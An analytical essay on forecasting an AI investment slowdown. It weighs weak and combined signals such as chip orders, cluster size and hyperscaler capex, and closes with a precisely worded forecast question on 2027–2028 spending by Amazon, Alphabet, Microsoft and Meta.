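A lead-lag test, the usual way to find out whether one series leads another, shifts one of them in time and looks for the shift at which they match best. OpenAI's history has only five gaps between generations, and any shift leaves at most four pairs of observations to compare. With five pairs, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and with four it has to exceed 0.95. Adding other developers helps less than it seems to, because they all buy from the same few chip makers and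 have all been through the same boom.

Secrecy makes the signs hard to read. Epoch AI says it has no great estimate of how much compute each of the five best-resourced developers uses.

Misreadings bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Suppose outsiders miss 30 percent of the clusters that shrink and wrongly report shrinkage in 30 percent of those that don't. In the invented example, they would then report a smaller cluster in 50 percent of cases before a slowdown and 40 percent of other cases. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.25, so a report of a smaller cluster raises the forecast from 15 percent to 18 percent instead of 26 percent.

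Estimates also change after publication. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It projected fewer in June 2026, then estimated more than 1.4 million in November. Anyone who concluded from the June figure that the site would be smaller would have had to reverse that conclusion five months later. The estimates are uncertain partly because the same cooling units can remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as Epoch AI's model assumes, depending on fan speed. Epoch AI also notes that companies define "operational" differently, with some counting from the date a site first draws power and others from the date its chips come online.

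Analysts also have to choose definitions. They can count numbered generations, all flagship releases or tenfold increases in compute, and can measure a cluster in chips, H100-equivalents, megawatts or dollars. They can define investment as capex with leases, capex without leases or chip sales. Together, these choices give 36 possible tests. If there were no relationship, about two of the 36 would still come out significant at the 5 percent level, and people would publish those rather than the others.

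The remedy is dull but effective: write down the definition, the lag and the threshold before the data arrive.

### Patterns worth more than either sign

Several weak signs can together be strong evidence if each rules out a different innocent explanation. The experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed often combined conditions in this way. Ten of their 25 questions on AI alignment joined conditions on different themes, and eight of those ten required all the conditions to be true. McCaslin and colleagues warn that nobody can work out the value of a combination from its parts unless they know how the parts are related.

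Falling chip orders, longer training runs and no larger site under construction would together be strong evidence of an investment slowdown, because other explanations for one sign tend not to explain the rest. Buyers may order fewer chips because they are waiting for a new generation, but that wouldn't stop them from starting new buildings. Training runs may lengthen because algorithms are improving more slowly, but that is no obvious reason to order fewer chips. Companies may go a while without building a larger site because they are spreading their chips over more sites, but then orders would hold up.

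An electricity shortage could still cause all three, because a company that can't power more chips has no reason to order them. Falling rental prices would make this explanation unlikely.

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Orders fall, runs lengthen, no larger site begun, rents fall | Buyers expect less demand | Large increase |
| Record site stalls, delivery times lengthen, rents rise | Shortage of power or chips | Small |
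| Final run shrinks, total compute and orders grow | Shift to post-training, as in 2025 | Almost none |
| Releases speed up, compute per generation and orders fall | Updates in place of new generations | Moderate increase |
| Record site grows, new orders and loans fall | Old orders hide a recent cut | Large increase |

Orders affect the forecast much more than either of the two visible signs does. In the bottom row, cluster size even moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

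Chip orders are mostly private, but chip makers' own investment plans are a public substitute. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, called TSMC's planned capex a good leading indicator of the industry's willingness to spend (Fortune, 2026). TSMC talks to all the hyperscalers and has to risk its own money before they do. In January it planned to spend about $54 billion in 2026, up 32 percent.

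Strong patterns are rare, which limits their value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pattern in the top row appears before 12 percent of slowdowns and 1 percent of the time otherwise, a ratio of 12. Seeing it would raise the forecast from 15 to 68 percent. But it would appear less than 3 percent of the time, so checking for it would remove only 4.7 percent of the uncertainty on average, about as much as the two weak signs do together when they share a cause.

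The pattern is absent in late 2026. Chip sales are still growing fast, and much larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2028, more than three times what Colossus 2 has now.

### A forecast question

The starting probability of a slowdown depends heavily on the threshold for counting one. Slok (2026) reports in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* that analysts on average expect hyperscaler capex to stay at roughly 3 percent of GDP from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4 percent in 2025. If they are right, spending will grow only as fast as the economy from 2028. A slowdown in the broad sense of slower growth would then be the expected outcome, and a starting probability of 15 percent would be far too low. That figure would suit a stricter definition, such as an outright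 fall in spending.

Analysts have underestimated capital spending before, though. In January 2026, Bank of America forecast AI and cloud capex of $641 billion for that year and $739 billion for 2027, according to Fortune. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend about as much in 2026 as the bank had forecast for 2027.

Forecasters can disagree about whether growth will exceed 10 percent, because that threshold is far below the growth of recent years but above what the analysts' average implies for 2028. Company accounts are a better source for the answer than Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, because Epoch AI revises those estimates and publishes the total cost of the chips without confidence intervals.

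> Will the combined cash capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta from October 1, 2027 to September 30, 2028 be less than 1.10 times the total for the previous 12 months? Capital expenditure here means purchases of property and equipment in the cash flow statements that the four companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, before subtracting any sales or incentives and excluding finance leases. The first published figure for each quarter counts, even if a company later restates it. The question resolves on November 30, 2028.

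Using full years keeps one late delivery or a lull between chip generations from deciding the answer. The question could still wrongly resolve "yes" if the companies moved a lot of construction into partners' accounts, as Meta has begun to do. It could also resolve "no" despite a considerable slowdown, such as to 30 percent growth. Forecasters who worry about that can set the threshold at 1.40 instead.

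A forecaster can test the two signs by recording a probability now and another whenever a sign appears, then comparing their Brier scores. Moving from 15 to 26 percent improves the score by 0.17 if the answer is yes and worsens it by 0.05 if the answer is no, so the change improves the expected score only if the true chance is above about 20 percent. One answer isn't enough to show whether the likelihood ratio was right. Repeating the question every year, with the dates moved forward, would slowly build the record of cases that is missing today.
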